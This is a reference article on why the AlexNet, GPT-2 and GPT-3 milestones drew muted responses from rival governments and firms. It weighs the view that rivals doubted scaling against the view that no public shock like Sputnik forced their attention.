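# AI milestones that failed to provoke rival governments or firms

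## The two effects of a demonstration and the three main cases

For most of its history, artificial intelligence research has advanced in public. AlexNet (2012), GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are three of its milestones, meaning results that clearly exceeded what came before them. The researchers published a paper on each one that any ministry or competing firm could read. All three results came from making simple neural networks much larger, an approach that became the basis of modern AI. Few governments hurried to respond, and their responses were usually muted, meaning absent, long delayed, or small compared with what the result implied. Firms' responses varied more, and some firms acted within months.

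### Information and motivation

A demonstration can affect a rival in two ways. The rival learns what can be done and roughly how, which is the informational effect. The rival may also come to want the capability, or a defence against it, more urgently, which is the motivational effect. People claim both effects in the familiar case of Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb that followed, so that case is a poor one for telling them apart.

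The best-known statement of the informational effect is by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy", a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener compared science to codebreaking. An enemy may mix nonsense into its traffic, so the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that a message is not gibberish. Physicists face the same uncertainty, because a problem they are working on may have no solution. Wiener held that "the largest single item of information" anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way there. He concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb was possible. Once that was known, he expected others to need "merely a few years" to build one.

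The fifty per cent is a figure of speech. Wiener expected quick imitation because able scientists and laboratories were already widespread, and his argument depends on that condition. Knowing that something is possible does little for a rival without the means to act on it, namely compute, expertise, money and organisation.

Wiener also recognized the role of motivation. Bohr, Fermi, Szilard and the other scientists on the American project came together from many countries without having been shown a working bomb. Wiener attributed this to an "extreme consciousness of emergency" in the face of the Nazi threat.

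The closest counterpart in the later literature is in *Information Hazards*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguished an "idea hazard" from an "attention hazard". An idea hazard arises when a general idea, or the mere proof that something is possible, helps someone to replicate it. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people to an idea that was already in the open literature. Bostrom was classifying harms, and attention is narrower than motivation, because a rival can study a result closely and still not want it. But the distinction also applies here, because a fact can be public for years before anyone with a budget notices it.

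Japan's Fifth Generation project motivated rivals while giving them very little information. In 1982 the Japanese government launched a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer around parallel processing and logic programming, but it had not yet built a machine. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, a collaboration between industry and universities. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) values the programme at £350 million, about £940 million in 2018 money, and describes it as a response to the Japanese project. The British government's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (1983), cited industry's "mounting concern" at "the increasing threat of overseas competition". The US Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on its own programme, also inspired by Japan's. The Japanese plan had a small informational effect, since it showed rivals which approach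 Japan had chosen. But both governments were responding to an announcement, and the project later failed commercially.

Zoe Cullen's *Innovation Race* (2025) reports an experiment on the reverse case, information without motivation, conducted within a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms. The researchers asked firms how many of their competitors used robotics and AI, then gave a random half of them the true figures. Most firms had guessed too low, by about 25 percentage points on average according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Of the firms given the true figures, 44.3% planned to adopt robotics by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. The informed firms also revised their expectations about competitors' use of AI, but did not significantly change their own AI plans.

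The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard relays several explanations. Roughly half the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Robotics is also a mature technology in Italian manufacturing, so a competitor's use of robots is a clearer signal than its use of AI, which may be only an experiment. The first explanation weakens the example, since a firm that has already decided needs no further push. The example is also limited because buying a product is very different from racing to invent one. The trial does establish that a rival can correct its beliefs without changing its plans.

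### The three milestones

All three systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which computes an output from a weighted average of its inputs. The weights are most of the network's parameters, or adjustable numbers, and researchers often use the parameter count as a rough measure of size. Training sets these parameters. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains the process with handwritten digits. The network begins with random weights. When it receives an image of a two, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network assigns to "2" and lower the probabilities of the other digits. After enough examples, the network usually classifies new images correctly. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point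 operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

**AlexNet** was an image classifier from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of 60 million parameters, trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. In that year's ImageNet contest, its five best guesses included the right label 85% of the time, ten percentage points more than the 2011 winner. The design differed little from networks of the 1990s, one of which had 60,000 parameters, and the team trained it on two video-game graphics cards. AlexNet showed that an old, unfashionable method worked far better at a much larger size.

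**GPT-2** was a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore also write. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages. It could answer questions, summarise and translate without training for any particular task, though mostly much less well than specialised systems. This showed that a model could gain many abilities from learning to predict the next word, and OpenAI expected those abilities to improve with more data and compute.

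**GPT-3** was the same kind of model, more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its parameters at once. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, though GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and inference.

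GPT-2 was only partly public from the first day. OpenAI published the paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, while acknowledging that some researchers could reproduce it.

GPT-3 was the strongest evidence so far for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making simple neural networks larger, with more data and compute, keeps producing new abilities. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2020, gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). GPT-2 had stayed below 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, and the first systems above that line were Go-playing programs from the laboratory DeepMind, published in 2017. GPT-3 took only about twice the estimated compute of one of them. Epoch AI estimates that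 compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it puts the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's total.

Gwern asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, a public event after which a government or firm sees catching up with a rival as urgent. Gwern wrote that the GPT-3 announcement appeared to have "sunk almost without a trace".

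### A ladder of responses

Much of the disagreement about whether rivals responded in these cases comes from people looking for different kinds of response. It helps to grade responses by how much they commit a rival to a course of action.

1. **Notice.** Officials or executives discuss the result. In June 2019 OpenAI testified in the US Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text, as OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records.
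2. **Imitation by researchers.** Scientists elsewhere build something similar. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI produced GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2, within months.
3. **Company investment.** A firm spends real money. Google bought the AlexNet team's company for $44 million within months of the contest.
4. **Government strategy paper.** A state commits itself to a direction, though not yet to much spending. The Alvey Committee's report, which came before the Alvey Programme, is an example.
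5. **Crash programme.** A state or firm gives a project money, people and political priority far above normal in order to catch up quickly. The wartime bomb project is the standard case. Alvey's £350 million over several years belongs somewhere between this rung and the one below.

Responses on the lower rungs are weak evidence of how a government has reacted. A university group can copy a model on its ordinary budget without its country's leaders ever hearing of it. A milestone can therefore lead to much imitation and company investment without any response on the top two rungs.

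Responses also differ in purpose. Some rivals try to build the capability, while others try to regulate it or defend against it. The 2019 congressional testimony concerned fakes, so it belongs to the second group. GROVER belongs to both because its developers copied the method, withheld the larger versions and used the model to study how to detect machine-written text. In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI asked governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress, which a state could have done in full without training a model. Anyone who counts only builders will miss governments that took the result seriously as a danger. Treating the two groups as one would make every new regulation look like a move in a race.

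### A rule for when a rival responds

A simple inequality helps to keep the competing explanations apart. It is this reference's own device and has no standing in the literature. A rival who is paying attention responds if

q × s × V > C

Here q is the rival's credence (its subjective probability) that the result leads somewhere important, and V is the stake, or what the rival would gain or avoid losing if it does. s is the share of V that the rival's response would secure, and C is the cost of that response, in the same units as V.

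Suppose V is 100, s is 0.2 and C is 5. The response could secure at most 20, so it is worth 5 only if q is above 0.25. A rival with q at 0.1 does nothing unless V exceeds 250. Because V, s and q are multiplied together, a very low value of any one can cancel high values of the others.

The rule applies to each rung of the ladder separately. For the same doubtful rival, with q at 0.1 and V at 100, a crash programme with s at 0.2 has an expected return of 2 but costs 5, so it fails the test. A strategy paper might secure only 2% of the stake, an expected return of 0.2, but it passes if it costs 0.1. The rival therefore publishes a strategy and builds nothing, which looks like hypocrisy or delay from outside but may simply be the result of applying the rule to each option.

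Both s and C depend on means. In *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains a theory of how military innovations spread, in which a state's choices are constrained by how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. Expensive innovations favour states that are already powerful, but innovations that require new routines can hurt those same states because their habits suit the old methods. A government with ample funds but no engineers who can train a large model therefore faces a low s, and more money alone may not raise it much.

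The four usual explanations for the muted response each involve a different obstacle, and each implies a different way to remove it.

| Explanation | Place in the rule | What should move the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals did not believe the results | q is low | Further results that confirm the first, even without publicity |
| No public shock forced attention | Nobody in authority weighs the terms at all | A conspicuous event, even one that teaches experts little |
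| Little seemed to be at stake | V is low | A use that touches wealth, security or prestige |
| Rivals did respond, but late, quietly and within their means | s is low or C is high for the larger responses | More compute, expertise or money |

"Did not believe" in the first row rarely means suspecting fraud. A reader could accept every number in the GPT-3 paper and still set q at 0.1 because they expected the gains to stop at the next model size. The informational effect mainly affects q. It also affects C somewhat, because a rival who knows roughly how something works wastes less money finding out. The motivational effect affects attention and V. The two effects can overlap, since a modest rise in q may be enough to motivate a rival when V is already very large.

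The rule leaves out what other rivals are doing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology and must trade safety against speed. In the model, revealing information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on what the states learn about their relative positions. A demonstration can therefore change s as well as q, because the rival learns how far behind it is.

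No one can observe q, s or V directly either, so it is possible to choose values that make the inequality fit any outcome after the fact. The third column of the table guards against this. If disbelief held governments back, they should have moved as confirming results accumulated, whether or not the public was watching. If they were instead not paying attention, a famous but technically modest event should have moved them sooner.

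## The view that rivals did not believe the results

The first explanation for the muted response is that able and well-funded rivals read the GPT-3 results and did not believe larger models would lead to anything important. Gwern argued this most fully in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which began as a commentary in the newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and grew over the following months.

### Money without conviction

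The argument works by elimination, from four premises:

1. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 about as much as earlier trends predicted, and its improvement curves had not bent.
2. The next steps were cheap by the standards of governments and large firms. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and that of a model with trillions of parameters at perhaps $10 million to $100 million. On the essay's figures, the Manhattan Project cost some 4,500 times as much as GPT-3 after inflation.
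3. Google Brain and DeepMind, two laboratories under the same parent company, had the hardware, the budgets and the people.
4. Neither seemed to be building such a model. By 26 October 2020, 152 days after the paper, no rival had published a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter system that Microsoft had released before GPT-3.

What remained, Gwern concluded, was that the rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", which no amount of money could buy.

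The essay supports this with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI. He recalled that most people in machine learning did not think large neural networks could be trained. He said the ideas already existed, but the field needed data and compute, and then the conviction that combining them would work. He mentioned "supervised" data, meaning examples that people have labelled, which AlexNet required and GPT-3 did not. The remark is therefore probably about AlexNet, and Gwern extended it to 2020.

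The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. Five months is a short time to plan, train and publish a very large model, so a firm that believed the paper on the first day might not have released one by October. Gwern's descriptions of the two laboratories also suggest different obstacles. DeepMind fits the theory well because, on Gwern's account, its leaders expected general intelligence to require discovering the right algorithms one by one, with scale as a help. But Gwern describes Google Brain as too practical to spend heavily on speculative research. That is at least partly a judgement about what the result was worth to Google, and a firm can make that judgement while believing the result.

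Governments hardly figure in the argument. Gwern thought a military Manhattan Project was unlikely because the US military would not let its developers use TensorFlow or PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and because governments were busy with the coronavirus. These reasons concern limited means and attention, so even if Gwern was right about the laboratories, the argument does not show that any government considered the scaling hypothesis and rejected it.

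### What GPT-3 taught specialists

GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, but the more surprising change was in how people could use it. Researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task into the prompt. For translation, they might type several English phrases with their French equivalents, then another English phrase, and let the model continue. They typically gave 10 to 100 examples ("few-shot"), but also tried a single example ("one-shot") and an instruction with no examples ("zero-shot").

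Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-3 scored 14.6% with an instruction alone and 29.9% with examples. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally gained more from the examples. Arithmetic improved abruptly between the 13-billion-parameter model, which was poor at it, and the full GPT-3, which could reliably add two-digit numbers and usually three-digit ones.

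The second lesson was about the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30 nats.

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when a model gets more parameters, data or compute. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. GPT-3 extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw only a slight departure from the line, if any. Gwern quotes the formula as

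L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where L is the loss and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C is 3,640. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. Ten times the compute would bring it down to about 1.55, and a thousand times to about 1.24.

Gwern then asked what a further fall of about 30% might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained by halving GPT-2's loss. The essay arrived at the halving by mistakenly comparing GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was roughly a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's case, because it means that a smaller improvement in prediction was enough to produce the new abilities. The next thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by a slightly larger percentage than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

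### "A disappointing paper"

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. Within days nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically, complained in a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" that GPT-3 was simply a bigger GPT-2. The blogger argued that GPT-2 had been a fundamental advance because people did not yet know what very large models could do. By 2020 they knew, and several groups had already built models larger than GPT-2.

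nostalgebraist also criticized the evidence that GPT-3 learned from examples. On one set of language tests, a first example helped, but further examples added little. In the arithmetic tests, Brown and colleagues gave the model 50 solved problems before asking it a new one, and nostalgebraist could not see what it could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. nostalgebraist argued that the model would hardly need 50 examples if it already knew arithmetic, and that if it was working out the rules afresh, that was a remarkable ability that deserved a proper test. nostalgebraist was impressed that GPT-3 could use the invented noun "farduddle" correctly in a sentence after being given a definition (a kind of fast jumping up and down), but the researchers had tried only six such words.

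Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern described the verdict "a disappointing paper" as the consensus of the time. The replies to nostalgebraist's post suggest that opinion was more divided. In an early and popular reply, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that the same design would become more capable with size, and that GPT-3 confirmed this. nostalgebraist also explained the post's harsh tone as an attempt to head off the hype that the name "GPT-3" was bound to cause. Because nostalgebraist expected too much excitement, the post is weak evidence of general indifference.

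The mood changed once OpenAI gave outsiders limited access through an API, which let their software send text to the model. By July, users were posting striking demonstrations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" and GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse" (quoted in the *Independent* and reproduced in Mind Matters, 2020). In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published examples of GPT-3's failures in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, GPT-3 continued a story about a lawyer without a clean suit by sending the lawyer to court in a bathing suit. Half a year after publication, the GPT-3 paper had won a Best Paper award and, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers were saying that the result had been obvious all along.

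### What the benchmarks missed

A specialist who knew GPT-3 only from its scores had good reason to be unimpressed. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, it scored 71.8. The best system scored 89.0, and BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0. On a component test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 got 49.4%, no better than guessing.

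The comparison favoured the older models, which had been fine-tuned, while GPT-3 saw 32 examples per task. A deeper problem was that nobody knew how much of the model's ability a prompt brought out. nostalgebraist discussed this in a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (signed nost, 2021). A language model is trained to continue text as a human writer might, mistakes included. It is not trained to show what it can do, so a wrong answer may mean that it lacks the ability or only that it has misinterpreted the prompt. nostalgebraist reasoned that if GPT-3 merely matched BERT-Large, then either the tests had failed to measure its ability or 500 times as many parameters had added almost nothing, but the scores alone could not show which.

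Later experiments favoured the first answer. Matt Brockman, an outside user, closed half the gap on the word-meaning test by rewriting the prompt, although Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without success. Gwern found that putting commas into long numbers markedly improved GPT-3's addition, because the model receives text in chunks that can split numbers awkwardly. Researchers then found that large language models reason better when the prompt includes worked steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes in a later revision that even adding "Let's think step by step" helps. The abilities these methods drew on were hard to see in the first published scores.

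The loss is no better a guide to what users will notice, because it averages over every token. Gwern gives the example of a model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random. Any reader would spot the errors at once, but correcting them all would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Kaplan and colleagues had warned more generally in January 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes.

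The people best placed to judge GPT-3 from its paper saw numbers that understated its abilities, while amateurs with API access could learn more by playing with it. This supports the disbelief view, because it shows how competent readers could underrate a fully public result. It also suggests that rivals may learn more from using a system than from reading a paper about it.

### Reasons to doubt

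Disbelief was also defensible, because a careful reader of OpenAI's research could have concluded that the scaling trend was about to end. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own power laws to fail eventually, because two of them contradict each other at large scale. They estimated that the two would cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 was already close, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.73.

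No theory could prove such a reader wrong. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model with no guarantee of holding everywhere. Other results had looked discouraging too. Brown and colleagues cite a 2020 paper which noted that doubling model size had gained only 1.5% on a test of predicting a passage's last word. The paper concluded that much larger scale was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best on that test by 18 percentage points. Even Gwern had thought, before GPT-3, that the curves were starting to bend.

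nost located the disagreement more exactly by splitting the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could keep falling until only the true randomness of language is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable step down in loss makes models noticeably more intelligent.

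nost accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. If the valuable abilities sit in the last sliver of loss, a perfectly reliable trend may take far too long to reach them. Gwern's own extrapolation shows how real the worry was. On the assumption that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, matching human prediction would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or some $10 trillion at 2020 prices. Gwern expected falling costs to bring that down to about $1 billion by 2038, and called the whole calculation irresponsible. A finance ministry would have agreed.

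What readers learn from a demonstration depends on what they already believe. Several of GPT-3's test scores, for example, stayed flat across the smaller models and rose at the largest size. nostalgebraist saw this as noise that a larger test would smooth out, while a commenter called dxu saw abilities switching on once a model was big enough and expected more to follow. The data could not settle the disagreement because each interpreted them through their own theory of what large models are.

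Another commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60% to 90% after GPT-3, but their credence in some form of transformative AI within five years rose only from 20% to 30%. The first change multiplies the odds by six and the second by about 1.7. A sceptic who began at 5% on transformative AI within five years and gave the evidence equal weight would end at about 8%. That sceptic would have learned from GPT-3 and made no error of logic, but would still have little reason to spend a large sum.

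Another way to play down GPT-3 is to say that it was roughly on schedule. In 2021, one forecaster plotted scores on the Penn Treebank language test and judged that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level in another year or two. The test measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, and GPT-3 had lowered the record from 35.8 to 20.5. But a trend in perplexity doesn't show when a model will learn to add or follow instructions, and Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. The argument also doesn't explain inaction well, because a rival who trusted the trend would have been unsurprised by GPT-3 but would also have expected the next model to be better, and so had a reason to start building it.

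### The forecast and its later corrections

Gwern predicted in 2020 that few organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In the same essay, he asked whether GPT-3 would start a race in which people casually discussed models a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics as well as text. An editorial note dated 19 October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." The note does not specify how much of the race was due to GPT-3 and how much to later systems.

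The change among laboratories was visible well before 2025. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by May 2022 several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and both DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. As the disbelief view predicts, well-equipped rivals acted after confirming results accumulated, without waiting for a public event. Gwern thought that most researchers still had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it. The essay offers little beyond impressions about governments. Gwern called China "overrated probably", but worried that Chinese research was going quiet as part of an arms race.

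In the 2022 forecasts, Gwern predicted that the large technology firms would keep their best models from the public for fear of embarrassment. Gwern later added a note calling this "the most important wrong prediction", because the launch of ChatGPT became a Sputnik moment and panicked the firms into releasing products. The firms had already been investing in scaling for some time and believed that larger models worked, but they hurried only after a competitor's public success.

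## The view that a public shock was missing

Governments may need a public shock even more than the technology firms did. A president or minister can deal with only a few problems at a time and leaves the rest to specialists. A technical paper usually reaches only those specialists, but leaders soon hear about a defeat that voters and newspapers can see. On this view, nobody in authority considered the significance of GPT-3 because nothing forced them to.

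### Windows and focusing events

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, sets out the standard account of how governments come to notice problems, based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. The account starts from the premise, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) put it, that problems do not receive attention just because people think they are important.

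Kingdon described three largely independent "streams". The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains solutions that experts have already worked out, and the politics stream contains the parties in office, the interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when someone can join a problem to an available solution while the politics are favourable. That person is often a "policy entrepreneur" who has been promoting the solution for years and has to act before the window closes.

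A focusing event, such as a crisis or disaster, can open a policy window. Wolfensberger (2007), in *From Sputnik to the Moon*, stresses Kingdon's view that such events rarely do this alone. They may reinforce an existing worry, serve as an early warning if later attention shows that the problem is widespread, or combine with similar events. American interest in energy policy, for example, rose after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, faded, and returned with the petrol queues of 1979.

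Kingdon's term also covered symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of policymakers. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes dropping both, because neither happens at a definite time and place. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, give Birkland's stricter definition, which has four conditions:

1. The event is sudden and relatively rare.
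2. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm.
3. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one area or community.
4. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls an event that meets all four criteria only a *potential* focusing event, because many such events change nothing. According to DeLeo and colleagues, a single event usually doesn't open a window for policy change, but experience of several is more likely to. Even great attention may not be enough. School shootings dominate the news but seldom change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

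The GPT-3 paper does not meet most of these conditions. It harmed nobody, it followed a visible series of smaller models, and specialists read it weeks before the public saw any demonstrations. If Birkland's conditions are roughly right, they are enough to explain why the paper did not reach the political agenda.

### What Washington knew before Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a 184-pound metal sphere. The American public had assumed that the United States would be first, although President Eisenhower's administration had known for years that it might not be.

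*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings that preceded Sputnik. In September 1954 the CIA official Richard Bissell wrote that either country could probably launch a small satellite within three years, and suggested that the United States go first for the prestige. A policy paper that Eisenhower approved in May 1955 also noted that the first country to launch would gain prestige. An intelligence estimate in December 1955 concluded that the Soviets could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958, and another in March 1957 concluded that they could do it before the end of that year. The government did not know the exact date. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in showing that it gave good warning, but the estimates date from before the launch.

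The United States could also have launched a satellite first. The historical chapter *Sputnik and the Race for Space* recounts that an army rocket climbed to 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to release a satellite, but officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one in the nose cone. Eisenhower had chosen a slower navy project, Vanguard, to keep the satellite separate from secret missile work. He also wanted a scientific satellite to establish that any country may fly over another in space, which would clear the way for American spy satellites.

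The administration did learn about Soviet rocketry from the launch. Eisenhower said that Sputnik's weight had astonished scientists, and his deputy defence secretary told the National Security Council that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed. But Eisenhower also had photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which showed that the Soviets were still testing long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. He could not use this evidence to calm the country without exposing the flights.

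### The reaction and the response

Members of Congress immediately saw Sputnik as a military threat. Senator Stuart Symington called it proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles, and Senator Richard Russell told his constituents that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning a public inquiry that same night, according to an aide's account in American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*.

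The United States suffered two more humiliations after Sputnik 1. On 3 November the Soviets orbited a much heavier satellite with a dog aboard, and on 6 December the rocket carrying the first Vanguard satellite exploded in front of the press. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, says in *Sputnik Moments* that American concern fully developed only after all three events. This fits the finding that windows tend to open after repeated experience.

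Historians disagree about whether the public panicked. Yanek Mieczkowski argues, against the familiar account of mass panic, that most Americans did not and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. Records from the time support him. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, reports a survey in which 13% of respondents thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, while 46% thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. A social psychologist at the seminar concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where leaders relied on the newspapers and overestimated how worried the public was.

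American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which the public seems less calm, with half of Americans believing that the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. In another survey, 80% thought that the United States was at least even or soon would be. The results are compatible, because people can think that a rival is ahead and still expect to catch up.

The government's response came within a year:

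- **Military research.** The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and put all military space work under it.
- **Defence spending.** The budget rose by about $2 billion. A committee that Eisenhower had appointed before Sputnik had recommended an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year, and its report added to the pressure, so Sputnik does not account for the whole increase.
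- **A civilian space agency.** Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA in July 1958, although he had at first wanted to leave space to the military.
- **Education.** The National Defense Education Act, signed in September 1958, paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

The education law is a good example of Kingdon's theory because the proposals existed before Sputnik created an opportunity to pass them. Federal aid to schools had met resistance in Congress for decades. The U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure* records that McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, suggested after the launch that a bill already under consideration might do better as a defence measure. Eisenhower's officials had separately begun planning support for science teaching before Sputnik.

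None of these measures was on the scale of the crash programme to land on the moon, which came in 1961, after the Soviets put the first man in space. Wolfensberger quotes the historian Michael Beschloss, who thought that Kennedy might never have asked Congress for $20 billion without that flight and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in the same month.

Sputnik is the model case for the shock view because the administration learned little new and still acted. Eisenhower had received accurate memos about prestige for years without hurrying, and he changed course under pressure from Congress and the press. But the satellite was news to most senators, who had not read the intelligence estimates. Some of what they inferred from it was wrong, since the Soviets could not yet fit a nuclear warhead into the rocket's nose cone or aim the rocket reliably. Part of the response therefore came from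 a change in what Congress believed.

The stake, V in the rule set out earlier, was also very high before the launch. Wolfensberger argues that the United States would have acted differently if an ally such as Britain had put up the first satellite. The shock drew attention to a stake that already existed, and a similar shock about something people thought trivial might have produced little beyond headlines. For Washington, at least, GPT-3 also lacked a foreign winner, because an American company had built it.

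### Why a result may not work as an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered a different reason for inaction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

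Yudkowsky argues that people in a group hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes his point that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. The alarm works well because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment.

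On this argument, an AI result is only ever ambiguous evidence of danger. Experts will disagree about what it means, and nobody has agreed in advance that a particular result is the signal to act. Yudkowsky therefore expected that taking artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) seriously would not become socially safe before it arrived. In the passage that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted, he warned that people who wait for social acceptance will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case only once it is essentially over.

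This differs from the claim that leaders are too busy to notice, because the students do notice the smoke. They hesitate because acting first carries a social penalty, which belongs under C in the rule. More publicity about the smoke would not necessarily help, but seeing one respected person stand up might. If officials in 2020 held back for this reason, we would expect some of them to have been privately worried about GPT-3 and waiting for others to act.

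Sputnik was an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, since after 4 October a senator could demand more missiles without seeming paranoid. But the danger was easy to infer from the satellite. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the connection himself in an interview that the *New York Times* published within a week. Inferring a threat to a country from a program that continues text takes many more steps, and experts disagreed about every one. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more plausible for general warnings about AI than for a result with an obvious military or commercial use. A company can panic over a competitor's popular product without forming any view about artificial general intelligence.

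Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more confident that governments would react. In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take AI more seriously as systems improved, that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to respond late and clumsily, as it had to Covid.

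DeLeo and colleagues found that the Covid pandemic does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because it built up over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one place. It still took over the agenda as case numbers rose. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on a similar buildup and does not need a single shock like Sputnik.

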